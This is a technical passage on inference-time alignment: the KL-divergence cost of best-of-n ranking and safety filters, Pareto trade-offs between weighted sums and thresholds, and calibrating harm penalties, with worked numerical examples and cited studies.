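Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the score favors 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only when all n draws are 0, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the true divergence approaches but never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. At n = 16 the formula gives 1.84 nats.

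The error arises because the output 1 fills every rank from 0.5 to 1. Best-of-n favors the top of that range, but shifting probability within the range doesn't change the distribution over outputs. Mroueh (2024) derives the same bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* from the data processing inequality, the theorem that applying the same transformation to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. His proof also covers tied scores, under a mild condition.

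Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer. That factor is 480 for n = 16, so the error is below 0.005 nats if no answer has a probability above 1 in 100,000. Answers of several paragraphs will usually meet this condition, but short factual ones often won't. When Beirami and colleagues tested a nine-billion-parameter model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula clearly overestimated the divergence with only about 20 candidates.

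They propose an estimate that uses the probability ε of the returned answer under the reference model:

(1 − ε)ⁿ · [ln n + (n − 1)·ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] · ln([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε).

If best-of-16 returns an answer that has probability 0.3, the estimate is 1.18 nats instead of 1.84. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate's average never falls below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

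The calculations below again assume that every answer has a tiny probability, except where ties are mentioned. The KL cost of a filter alone does not depend on this assumption.

### The cost of a filter alone

Suppose an answer from the reference model passes the filter with probability p, and the system samples until one passes. The returned answers then have the distribution

π_pass(y) = π₀(y)/p if y passes, and 0 otherwise.

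The ratio π_pass(y)/π₀(y) is 1/p for every answer the system can return, so its average logarithm is

KL(π_pass ‖ π₀) = ln(1/p).

A filter that accepts half of all answers gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the unfiltered distribution. One that accepts a quarter gives 1.39 nats, and one that accepts 5% gives 3.00. The divergence depends only on the acceptance probability, so a safety classifier and a spelling check that accept the same fraction of answers give the same value.

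No other way of making every answer pass is cheaper. Let π be any distribution that gives failing answers zero probability. For a passing answer, π₀(y) = p · π_pass(y), so

ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) = ln(π(y)/π_pass(y)) + ln(1/p).

Averaging over the answers that π produces gives

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ π_pass) + ln(1/p).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the total is at least ln(1/p), and only π_pass reaches that minimum. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof and points out that π_pass preserves the relative probabilities of passing answers. If one passing answer was 100 times as likely as another before filtering, it still is afterwards, so the filter does not distort what the model learned about the topics that remain.

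Blocking forbidden words during generation lacks this property. Kim and colleagues give the example of banning the word "malaria". Filtering whole answers also reduces the frequency of openings that lead toward the word, such as a sentence about mosquitoes raising the risk of something. Removing the word only when the model is about to write it leaves those openings as common as before.

In an invented example, half of a model's answers open with A and half with B. The banned word follows A 90% of the time and never follows B. Filtering whole answers then has an acceptance probability of 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55 and a KL divergence from the original model of ln(1/0.55) = 0.60 nats. Blocking the word only at the step where it would appear still leaves half the answers opening with A, all of them now with continuations that used to make up only 5% of the total. The divergence is then 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.05)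 + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.5) = 1.15 nats, almost twice as much, though both methods remove the word completely.

A developer who doesn't know p can estimate the KL divergence, ln(1/p), by counting attempts until an answer passes. Beirami and colleagues prove that if the Mth answer sampled is the first to pass, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals ln(1/p) on average. The sum is 1.83 when the first pass comes on the fourth attempt, and 0 when it comes on the first. Single estimates are rough, so the developer has to average over many runs.

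It is also a mistake to calculate the average KL divergence using the average acceptance probability across prompts. If 90% of answers pass on half the prompts and 10% pass on the other half, the average acceptance probability is 50%, which would give a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. The actual average is (0.11 + 2.30)/2, or 1.20 nats, because the difficult prompts raise it far more than the easy ones lower it.

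### Adding a ranking

The identity for KL(π ‖ π₀) holds for any rule that returns only passing answers, including one that ranks them. Suppose the system samples until exactly m answers have passed and returns the one with the highest ranking score. This is best-of-m with π_pass as the starting model, so its distance from π_pass is ln m − (m − 1)/m. Adding the filter's cost gives

KL = ln(1/p) + ln m − (m − 1)/m.

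If a quarter of samples pass the filter (p = 0.25) and the ranking picks the best of four passing answers (m = 4), filtering adds 1.39 nats to the KL divergence and ranking adds 0.64, for a total of 2.02. Collecting the four passing answers takes 16 samples on average.

In practice a system is more likely to sample a fixed number n, so that the number of passing answers varies. Suppose it discards any pool in which no answer passes. To find the cost, put all possible answers in a single order, with every failing answer below every passing one and the ranking score deciding the order within each group. If q = 1 − p, failing answers take up the ranks from 0 to q and passing answers the ranks from q to 1. The top answer in the pool has density n·u^(n−1), as before. A pool is empty of passing answers when its top answer ranks below q, which happens with probability qⁿ. Discarding those pools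 removes the density below q and divides the rest by 1 − qⁿ:

n·u^(n−1)/(1 − qⁿ), for u between q and 1.

The average logarithm of this density is

ln n − ln(1 − qⁿ) + (n − 1)/(1 − qⁿ) · ∫ n·u^(n−1) · ln u du, with the integral running from q to 1.

Since uⁿ·ln u − uⁿ/n has the derivative n·u^(n−1)·ln u, the integral equals −(1 − qⁿ)/n + qⁿ·ln(1/q). Substituting it gives the total:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n − ln(1 − qⁿ) + (n − 1)·qⁿ·ln(1/q)/(1 − qⁿ).

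The first two terms are the cost of plain best-of-n. The other two come from discarding pools, and they vanish when almost every pool has a passing answer. The filter's part is still ln(1/p), and the ranking accounts for the rest. For n = 16:

| Acceptance probability p | Pools with no passing answer | Filter (nats) | Ranking (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 0% | 0 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
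| 0.5 | 0.002% | 0.69 | 1.14 | 1.84 |
| 0.25 | 1% | 1.39 | 0.50 | 1.89 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| 0.05 | 44% | 3.00 | 0.02 | 3.02 |

Until p falls to about 0.25, the filter mostly replaces KL divergence that the ranking would have contributed, and adds little to the total. With a stricter filter, the total rises and the ranking has almost no effect. At p = 0.05, two thirds of the pools with any passing answer have exactly one, so there is nothing to rank. The system also needs about 29 samples for each answer it returns, because it discards the 44% of pools in which no answer passes. In fine-tuning, a discarded pool leaves a prompt without a training answer.

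With p = 0.25, a fixed pool of 16 contains four passing answers on average, but selecting from it gives a KL divergence of 1.89 nats from the starting model, compared with 2.02 when the system collects exactly four. The number of passing answers varies from pool to pool, so the returned answers are a mixture of best-of-2, best-of-3, best-of-4 and so on. Ranking adds an average of 0.61 nats across the parts of this mixture, slightly less than the 0.64 it adds for best-of-4. The KL divergence of a mixture is never greater than the average for its parts, and ranking adds only 0.50 nats for the mixture as a whole.

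### One budget for two scores

The derivation of ln n − (n − 1)/n doesn't depend on what the score measures, because the ranks of the reference model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under any scoring rule without ties. Balashankar and colleagues note that this holds for any reward model and language model. Any rule that ranks all the candidates without ties therefore gives the same KL divergence at the same n. With 16 candidates, the divergence is 1.84 nats whether the rule picks the answer with the highest plain sum of scores, the highest log-sigmoid sum, or the first place in alphabetical order.

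This includes ranking by a sum with a very large penalty for failing the filter, which puts every passing answer above every failing one. The KL divergence is then 1.84 nats at every value of p. The totals in the table are higher only because filter-then-rank never returns a failing answer.

KL divergence shows how much a filter reduces the influence of the ranking score, but not whether filtering is better than adding the scores. With 16 candidates and p = 0.25, the filter accounts for 1.39 of the 1.89 nats. The remaining 0.50 falls between the KL divergences of best-of-3 (0.43) and best-of-4 (0.64), so the ranking score has about as much influence as it would in a pool of three or four. Restoring roughly the ranking strength of best-of-16 requires 64 candidates, which raises the ranking part to 1.79 nats and the total to 3.17. Selecting less strongly on the ranking score can be an advantage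 if that score is unreliable.

The same arithmetic limits how strict a filter can be. If a developer will accept at most K nats, a filter with an acceptance probability below e^(−K) exceeds the limit before any ranking. For a limit of 1.84 nats, the minimum acceptance probability is about 16%. A weighted sum also divides its movement between the two scores, in amounts that depend on the weights, how widely each score varies and how closely the two are related.

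Ties lower the KL divergence when the system breaks them at random. Suppose a system with 16 candidates and p = 0.25 picks at random among the passing answers, or among all 16 when none passes. Its divergence is 1.32 nats rather than the 1.84 given by the formula, because a pass-or-fail score leaves most of the candidates unordered. Scores with only a few levels, such as ratings from 1 to 5, also produce a lower divergence than the formula gives if ties are broken at random.

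### The best policy depends on the limit

A developer can also set a threshold on the ranking score itself, for example by returning a random answer from the top quarter. Whether this is a good way to raise the average score depends on which kind of movement the developer wants to limit.

If the limit is on KL divergence, the best policy is an exponential tilt. The tilt is π_γ(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/γ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition into KL(π ‖ π_γ) and rearranging gives, for any policy π,

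(average of r under π) − γ · KL(π ‖ π₀) = γ · ln Z − γ · KL(π ‖ π_γ).

The right-hand side is largest when π equals π_γ, because its last term is then zero. Any other policy with the same or a smaller divergence from the reference model therefore has a lower average score.

A different limit, on the density ratio π(y)/π₀(y), leads to a threshold. This ratio is how many times likelier selection has made an answer. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) penalize policies whose density ratio exceeds a chosen value M. They prove that if the penalty is large enough, the best policy keeps the top 1/M of the reference model's answers in their original proportions and discards the rest. With a strict cap, this happens because a developer raises the average score most by making the highest-scoring answer M times as likely, then the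 next one, and so on. Once the probabilities of the top 1/M of answers have been multiplied by M, they add up to one, so no probability is left for the others.

A cap on the density ratio protects against rare failures in a way a KL limit does not. If one in 1,000 of the reference model's answers has some hidden defect, a policy with the ratio capped at M = 4 returns such answers at most four times in 1,000, however high they score. Best-of-n has a density ratio of up to n, so its guarantee weakens as the pool grows. To avoid this, Sriraman and Block sample N answers and return a random one from the top N/M. Increasing N then makes the threshold more accurate without raising the cap.

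Under a KL limit, thresholds do considerably worse than tilts. Suppose a score is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Keeping only answers above the median raises the mean to 0.80, with a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. A tilt with strength 1/γ = t shifts the distribution up by t without changing its shape, with a KL divergence of t²/2 nats, so it reaches the same mean with 0.32 nats. Mroueh proves that no policy can do better here, because the gain in the mean is at most the square root of 2 · variance · KL for any score whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

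| Rule | Mean score | KL (nats) | KL of a tilt with the same mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top half | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Keep the top quarter | 1.27 | 1.39 | 0.81 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.56 |

A threshold at the median uses more KL than the tilt with the same mean because it treats all the answers above it alike. It doubles the probability of both an answer just above the median and one three standard deviations above it. The tilt makes the higher answer about eight times as likely and the lower one slightly less likely than before. The tilt raises the mean more per nat because it favors extreme scores, which a cap on the density ratio prevents.

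Thresholds do save compute. Keeping only answers that score in the top quarter takes four samples on average. By the formulas of Beirami and colleagues, the result outscores a random answer from the reference model 87.5% of the time, compared with 80% for best-of-4. Best-of-10 wins 91% of the time at a divergence of 1.40 nats, about the same as for the top quarter, but it takes ten samples.

These objections don't apply to a filter for a requirement that is truly pass or fail. If the score is 1 for passing answers and 0 for failing ones, a tilt raises the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. As the tilt gets stronger, its distribution approaches the filter's.

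### How close ranking comes to a tilt

Best-of-n tilts the reference model by the logarithm of an answer's rank u, since its density ratio n·u^(n−1) equals n·e^((n−1)·ln u). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works out when this matches a tilt by the original score. The two agree exactly only if the score has a maximum and the answers' distances below it follow an exponential distribution. They also agree approximately for long outputs if the score is a sum of terms that each depend on neighboring tokens and n grows exponentially with output length. In that case, the divergence between them, divided by output length, shrinks to zero as outputs get longer, though generating that many candidates is impractical for most real answers.

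Randomly varying the number of candidates brings best-of-n closer to a tilt. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) set the number to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of this method exceeds that of a tilt with the same average score by at most 0.007 nats.

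Filtering a fixed pool automatically varies the number of candidates left to rank. Let v be an answer's rank among passing answers only, so that u = q + p·v. The density of the winner's v is proportional to (1 − p·(1 − v))^(n−1). When p is small, this is approximately proportional to e^((n−1)·p·v), an exponential tilt of the rank. The approximation is good even when p isn't very small. At n = 16 and p = 0.25, the KL divergence from the ranking step is less than 0.001 nats above the minimum needed to reach the same average rank among passing answers.

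## The trade-offs that filters and weighted sums can reach

A filter can return good answers that no weighted sum would pick from the same pool. Over many prompts, however, weighted sums reach higher average scores for the same KL divergence. A sum therefore suits a developer who cares about average scores, while a filter suits one who wants few answers to fall below a minimum standard. Ranking the answers that pass a filter by a weighted sum keeps most of both advantages.

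### What each rule can pick from one pool

A weighted sum can miss answers on the Pareto front, as it does in the earlier pool of four. The helpfulness and safety scores were 6 and −2 for A, 1.5 and 1.5 for B, 3 and 0.2 for C, and −1 and 4 for D. No answer beats another on both scores, so all four are on the pool's Pareto front, but every choice of weights selects A or D.

To see why, suppose a system returns A 40% of the time and D 60% of the time. Its average helpfulness is 0.4 · 6 − 0.6 · 1 = 1.8, and its average safety is −0.4 · 2 + 0.6 · 4 = 1.6. Both are higher than B's 1.5, so the mixture has a higher weighted sum than B under any weights. The mixture's sum is an average of the sums for A and D, so at least one of those two must also exceed B's. The same argument rules out C, because returning A 60% of the time and D 40% gives averages of 3.2 and 0.4.

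On a graph of helpfulness against safety, B and C lie below the straight line from A to D. Except when there are ties, a weighted sum can select only answers at the corners of the convex hull, which is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points.

Filter-then-rank can select any answer on the Pareto front if the safety threshold is set to that answer's safety score. If a more helpful answer also passed the filter, it would be at least as safe, so the first answer would not be on the front. As the threshold rises in the four-answer pool, the selected answer changes from A to C above −2, then to B above 0.2 and to D above 1.5.

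Suppose a pool has 16 answers with independent, normally distributed scores for helpfulness and safety. On average, 3.4 of the answers are on the front, and a weighted sum can reach 2.6 of those. The k-th most helpful answer is on the front only if it is the safest of the top k, which has probability 1/k, so the average number on the front is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16, or 3.4. As the weights shift from helpfulness to safety, the winner changes once for each edge of the hull that faces the upper right. Numerical integration gives the hull 6.3 edges on average, and by symmetry a quarter of them, about 1.6, face that way. Adding the first winner to these 1.6 changes gives an average of 2.6 reachable answers.

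The choice of rule matters more as scores are added. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) show in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* that with m independent scores, the probability that one of two random options beats the other on every score is 1/2^(m−1), which is 1/2 for two scores and 1/16 for five. In their simulated problems, fewer than 5% of the options were on the Pareto front with two scores, about half were with seven, and over 99% were with 20. A developer who scores answers on many separate safety rules may therefore find that almost every candidate is on the front.

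### The epsilon-constraint and Chebyshev methods

Researchers in multi-objective optimization, the study of decisions with conflicting goals, have long known that weighted sums can miss parts of a front. Allmendinger and colleagues recommend nonlinear ways of combining the goals when the front is not convex. Two classical ones are the epsilon-constraint and Chebyshev methods.

The epsilon-constraint method maximizes one goal while requiring each of the others to reach a set level. Filter-then-rank is this method applied to a pool of answers. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) uses the same idea to train language models, maximizing a primary score while keeping the secondary scores above adjustable thresholds. Badly chosen thresholds can be impossible to meet or so low that they have no effect. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore takes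 its thresholds from the sorted scores of points already on the Pareto front, in a way that guarantees a result on the front.

The Chebyshev method starts from an ideal point that combines the best value of each score, which in the four-answer pool is 6 for helpfulness and 4 for safety. It then selects the answer with the smallest value of

max( w_h · (6 − h), w_s · (4 − s) ),

the larger of its two weighted shortfalls. With equal weights of 1, the values are 6 for A, 4.5 for B, 3.8 for C and 7 for D, so C wins. With weights of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on safety, they are 3.6, 1.8, 2.3 and 2.8, so B wins. This method can reach both answers that a weighted sum misses because only the worse shortfall counts, and a very good score can't make up for it. The log-sigmoid sum limits compensation less abruptly and also picks B.

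When two answers tie on one score, these methods can return the one that is worse on the other. For example, a rule that ranks by helpfulness alone may return the less safe of two equally helpful answers. Breaking ties by the filter score prevents this. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) note in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that weighted sums have the same problem when a weight is zero.

### Average scores over many answers

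The gaps in a pool disappear if the developer cares only about average scores. If a system flips a fair coin for each answer to choose between two policies within K nats of the reference model, its average scores are halfway between theirs. Its KL divergence is also at most K, because the divergence of a mixture never exceeds the average divergence of its parts. A biased coin can reach any other point on the straight line between the two policies' scores. The average scores that policies within K nats can reach therefore form a convex set, so weighted sums don't miss any of the best trade-offs.

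Through every point on the front of a convex set, one can draw a straight line with the whole set on one side. The slope of this line gives the weights for which that point has the highest weighted sum. Under a binding KL limit, the policy with the highest average of a given score is an exponential tilt by that score. So exponential tilts by weighted sums trace the entire front, and no filter within the same limit can beat any of these tilts on both averages.

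An epsilon constraint on the average safety score leads to the same policies. The developer sets a minimum average safety score instead of a weight, and the best policy is the tilt with the smallest safety weight that reaches that minimum. The Chebyshev method also selects a policy on this front, at the point where the weighted shortfalls are equal. For averages, the three methods differ only in what the developer specifies.

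Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) show in *SURF* that, under some technical conditions, weighted sums also reach the whole front in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They warn that evenly spaced weights usually crowd many solutions into one part of the front. Their method estimates how quickly the averages change with the weight, then chooses weights that space the results evenly.

### An example with two normal scores

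Suppose the ranking score and the filter score are independent and normally distributed under the reference model, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weighted sum with weights cos θ and sin θ then has the same distribution, and the highest of 16 such sums averages 1.77. The selected answer has an average ranking score of 1.77 · cos θ and an average filter score of 1.77 · sin θ, so changing the weights moves this pair along a quarter circle of radius 1.77. Tilts with the same KL divergence as best-of-16, 1.84 nats, lie on a slightly larger circle of radius 1.92.

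We can also filter on one score at its median and rank the answers that pass by the other. The filter score then averages 0.80, and the ranking doesn't change this because the scores are independent. About eight answers pass. The highest of exactly eight normal scores averages 1.42, but the number that pass varies, which lowers the average to 1.40. The pair (1.40, 0.80) is 1.61 from the origin, well inside the quarter circle. The KL divergence is the same to two decimal places.

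The table compares this filter with three weighted sums.

| Rule, with 16 candidates | Average ranking score | Average filter score | Answers below the filter median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter at the median, then rank | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0% |
| Sum with the same ranking average | 1.40 | 1.08 | 10% |
| Sum with equal weights | 1.25 | 1.25 | 6% |
| Sum with few failures | 0.88 | 1.53 | 1% |

The sum in the second row gives the filter score 0.77 times the weight of the ranking score. Its average ranking score is the same as the filter's and its average filter score is 0.28 higher, but one in ten of its answers falls below the median filter score. The sum is better if the filter score measures style, because those answers hardly matter. If every answer below the median is dangerous, the higher average doesn't make up for them.

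A developer can reduce the failures by putting more weight on the filter score, but this lowers the ranking average. To get failures down to 1%, the filter score needs 1.73 times the weight of the ranking score, and the ranking average falls to 0.88. The filter has no failures and keeps a ranking average of 1.40. It is more efficient here because it doesn't use selection pressure to raise filter scores that are already high enough.

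Evenly spaced weights can be a poor way to explore the front because they may cover it unevenly. In the same example, suppose the ranking score's standard deviation, in raw units, is five times the filter score's. If a developer shifts the raw weight from the ranking score to the filter score in four equal steps, those steps cover 4%, 8%, 22% and 66% of the quarter circle.

### When the scores are correlated

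How much a filter lowers the ranking score of the selected answer depends on the correlation between the scores. When the scores are independent, a filter that removes answers below the median filter score removes the top-ranked of 16 answers half of the time. This happens 20% of the time with a correlation of 0.45 and 80% of the time with a correlation of −0.45.

| Correlation | Ranking average of the filter | Filter average of the filter | Filter average of a sum with the same ranking average | Share of the sum's answers below the median |
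|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.67 | 1.07 | 1.26 | 6% |
| 0 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 10% |
| −0.45 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 16% |

When the scores conflict, the weighted sum beats the filter by more on average scores, but a larger share of its answers fail. The choice between the two rules therefore matters most on prompts where more helpful answers tend to be less safe. On ordinary requests, where a helpful answer is usually also safe, the two rules will often return the same answer.

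The relevant correlation is between the two scores across candidate answers to the same prompt. A correlation over a whole dataset can be misleading, because answers to some prompts may score high on both measures and answers to others low on both, even if the two measures conflict sharply among the candidates for each prompt.

### A sum inside a filter

Filter-then-rank ignores differences in filter score among the answers that pass. It may therefore choose an answer with a slightly higher ranking score over one with a much higher filter score. A developer can account for these differences by ranking the passing answers on a weighted sum of both scores.

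In the example with independent scores, suppose the system filters at the median and then ranks by the ranking score plus half the filter score. The ranking score averages 1.33 and the filter score averages 1.07. Compared with using the same filter and ranking by the ranking score alone, the ranking average is 0.07 lower and the filter average is 0.27 higher. Compared with the plain sum in the second row of the earlier table, the filter average is almost the same and the ranking average is slightly lower, but no selected answer has a filter score below the median. If the two scores are weighted equally after filtering, the ranking average is 1.15 and the filter average is 1.32, only about 0.02 inside the quarter circle.

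Giving the filter score a small weight in the ranking lowers the winner's ranking score only slightly, because it changes the winner only when the top passing answers have similar ranking scores. When the weight is near zero, the gain in the filter score is proportional to the weight, while the loss in the ranking score is proportional to the square of the weight. Google's LaMDA used its safety score only as a filter, with no weight in the ranking.

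### Randomizing between answers or rules

Choosing at random between two rules usually gives poor averages. With 16 candidates, a system that ranks by each score half the time averages 0.88 on both. A sum with equal weights averages 1.25 on both, and 1.01 with only eight candidates. The averages from random choice lie on the straight line between the two ends of the quarter circle, well inside the curve.

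Randomizing between answers is more useful when the pool is fixed and the limit applies to an average. Suppose the answers returned from the four-answer pool must have an average safety of at least 0. The best single answer that meets this limit is C, with a helpfulness of 3. Returning A two thirds of the time and D one third of the time gives an average safety of exactly 0 and an average helpfulness of 3.67, but it means returning an unsafe answer two thirds of the time.

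The two answers in this mixture, A and D, tie for the highest weighted sum under the score h + 1.17s. Both score 3.67, ahead of B at 3.25 and C at 3.23. The best mixture under a limit on an average always divides its probability among answers that tie for the highest sum at some exchange rate. *Safety Game* finds such a mixture with a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a sum under limits. It effectively uses a weighted sum whose exchange rate changes from prompt to prompt. The system adds a stock refusal to every pool, so a safe choice is always available, and measures helpfulness and risk relative to that refusal. In 14 of 20 combinations of models and benchmarks, it gave the best balance of safety and helpfulness among the methods tested.

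The earlier experiment, in which this method selected more safe answers than the best threshold filter, therefore comes close to directly comparing a filter and a sum on the same candidates. Its result depended on the classifier overestimating risk.

### Limits on averages and limits on single answers

A safety limit can apply to each answer, to the average for each prompt, or to the average over all prompts. A filter enforces the first, which is the strictest. *Safety Game* limits the average for each prompt. A limit on the average over all prompts is the loosest, because very safe answers to harmless questions can offset dangerous answers to others. For example, if 95% of answers have a harm score of −5 and 5% have a score of 10, the average is −4.25, which meets a limit of −4.

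*Every Sample Counts* (2026) compares the two extremes in supervised fine-tuning, constraining the average over training examples and constraining every example. Models trained under average constraints could compete on helpfulness when their safety scores were low, but models that unsafe might have no practical value.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, propose a best-of-n rule that limits the harm of each answer without a strict filter. It selects the answer with the highest value of

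r(y) − λ · max(c(y) − d, 0),

where r is the helpfulness reward, c is the estimated harm or cost, d is the highest acceptable cost and λ is a fixed penalty. Answers within the limit lose nothing, and the others lose λ for each point above it. Pandit and colleagues prove that if the pool contains an acceptable answer and λ is at least R/ε, where R is the highest possible reward, the selected answer's cost is at most d + ε.

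The proof is by contradiction. An answer more than ε over the limit would score less than R − λε, which is at most 0, while an acceptable answer would score at least 0. This last bound requires rewards that are never negative. If rewards can be as low as −R, an acceptable answer may score −R, so λ must be at least 2R/ε. With rewards between −6 and 6 and a tolerance of 0.1, the penalty must be at least 120 per point over the limit. A penalty this large makes the rule almost the same as filter-then-rank whenever at least one answer passes. The guarantee covers only the estimated cost, so it does not protect against harm that the cost model does not detect.

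In a test with 80 prompts and ten candidates per prompt, an expert judged 76 of the selected answers to be safe and 73 to be both safe and helpful. Pandit and colleagues applied the same selection rule to answers from a model trained with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits average cost during reinforcement learning. Of the answers selected from that model, 49 were safe and 44 were both safe and helpful. Because the candidates came from two models, these results don't show how the penalty compares with a weighted sum.

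Another of their experiments isolates the effect of the penalty, though during training. When they kept Safe RLHF's cost model and replaced its adjustable weight on cost with a fixed penalty above the limit, the share of safe answers rose from 64.0% to 70.3%. With their own cost model, the same change raised it from 75.3% to 93.6%. These runs penalized average cost, so the gain did not come from limiting each answer separately. Too large a penalty, with λ set to 30, moved all the trained model's answers into the safe region but made many of them much less helpful.

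### Finding the weight for a given limit

A developer who wants to limit average harm must still find the right weight. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate it from a sample of prompts and answers. Their method, LARA, ranks answers by r − λc, where r is the reward and c is the harm score, and chooses the weight λ so that average harm stays within a limit τ.

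The calculation assumes that the system returns answers from an exponential tilt of the reference model by (r − λc)/β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. LARA looks for the λ, zero or greater, that minimizes

g(λ) = β · E_x[ ln E_y[ e^((r − λc)/β) ] ] + λτ.

The inner average E_y covers the reference model's answers to one prompt, and the outer average E_x covers the prompts. The first derivative of g is τ minus the average cost under the tilt, and the second is the average variance of the cost within each prompt, divided by β. A variance can't be negative, so g is convex and the average cost never rises as λ increases. A binary search can therefore find the right λ by moving higher when the average cost is above the limit and lower otherwise.

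Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on two language models with three billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. They calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgments of helpfulness and harm, with 20 answers per prompt. To be cautious, they repeated the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of the data and used the 97.5th percentile. This gave a λ of 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen. For Llama they also varied the limit and measured the average cost of best-of-20, with lower costs meaning safer answers:

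| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

Each further reduction in cost requires a larger increase in λ, because few answers in the pools are much safer than those already chosen. At λ = 17, helpfulness barely affects which answer is chosen.

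Chittepu and colleagues used larger reward and cost models to score the selected Llama answers on 1,024 test prompts. Best-of-20 with no penalty gave very harmful answers. Among methods that leave the model unchanged, the calibrated λ gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety. Raising λ to 2.0 lowered helpfulness and added little safety. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better than all of these methods.

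When GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers, however, its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness barely changed with λ. Over all methods and values of λ, its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the larger reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge the two qualities into a general impression, and they prefer the specialized models for judging the trade-off. That is plausible, but the flat ratings could also mean that the penalty changed cost-model scores more than it changed the harm another judge would notice. Human ratings of the same answers could help decide between the two explanations.

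### Is the calibrated weight exact for best-of-n?

For the tilt, the calibrated λ corresponds to the solution of the problem with a limit on average cost. Chittepu and colleagues state the same for best-of-n, where it is only approximately true because the strength of the tilt depends on β, the strength of best-of-n depends on the number of candidates, and the calculation does not match the two.

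The example with normal scores shows how large the error can be. Suppose reward and cost are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, β is 1, and the limit on average cost is −1. The tilt has an average cost of −λ, so the calibrated λ is 1. Best-of-n with this λ has an average cost of −0.73 with four candidates, −1.01 with eight and −1.25 with 16. It therefore exceeds the limit with four candidates and is stricter than necessary with 16. With 16 candidates, lowering λ to 0.69 meets the limit exactly and raises the average reward from 1.25 to 1.46.

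LARA's results show a similar but small mismatch. With no penalty, best-of-20 had an average cost of −3.503, just inside a limit of −3.50. The smallest sufficient λ was therefore 0, but LARA's λ was 0.07, which gave an average cost of −3.64. Some of the excess may come from using the 97.5th percentile. Chittepu and colleagues advise using at least as many candidates as in the calibration, since the right λ depends on how far best-of-n moves from the reference model.

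They prove a bound on the error from calibrating with a limited sample, but it is too loose to help at this scale. Suppose β is 1, rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, and the search covers λ from 0 to 1. With 20 answers per prompt, one term of the bound allows an error of about 345 in the average cost, although no error could exceed 2. The evidence that the calibration works therefore comes from the table of measured costs. A developer can avoid the mismatch more simply by running best-of-n itself on the calibration prompts, measuring the average cost for several values of λ, and keeping the smallest λ that meets the limit.

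None of this limits the cost of a single answer. LARA constrains the average cost over all prompts, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling only the average can miss rare but severe failures. A developer who needs to prevent such failures can apply a filter first, then rank the remaining answers by the calibrated sum.

### The case for thresholds on secondary scores

Thresholds make the most sense when higher scores stop mattering beyond some point. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) argues that many qualities of an answer are like this. It draws on Herbert Simon's proposal from the 1950s that people often satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. For language models, this means maximizing a main score, such as helpfulness, and requiring the others only to reach an acceptable level.

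To test the idea, the researchers sampled 20 answers per prompt from a seven-billion-parameter model and scored them with a reward model for harmlessness. The scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so raising scores above −12 could prevent few additional failures. Whether −12 is good enough depends on how serious the remaining harmful answers are.

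SITAlign applies thresholds as the model generates text. At each step, it considers ten possible next tokens and estimates the final scores each would lead to by sampling continuations. It then calculates a weight for each secondary score from its threshold and draws the next token from the model's distribution tilted by the weighted sum. Because the thresholds apply to expected scores, SITAlign is closer to LARA than to a filter, but its weights change from token to token.

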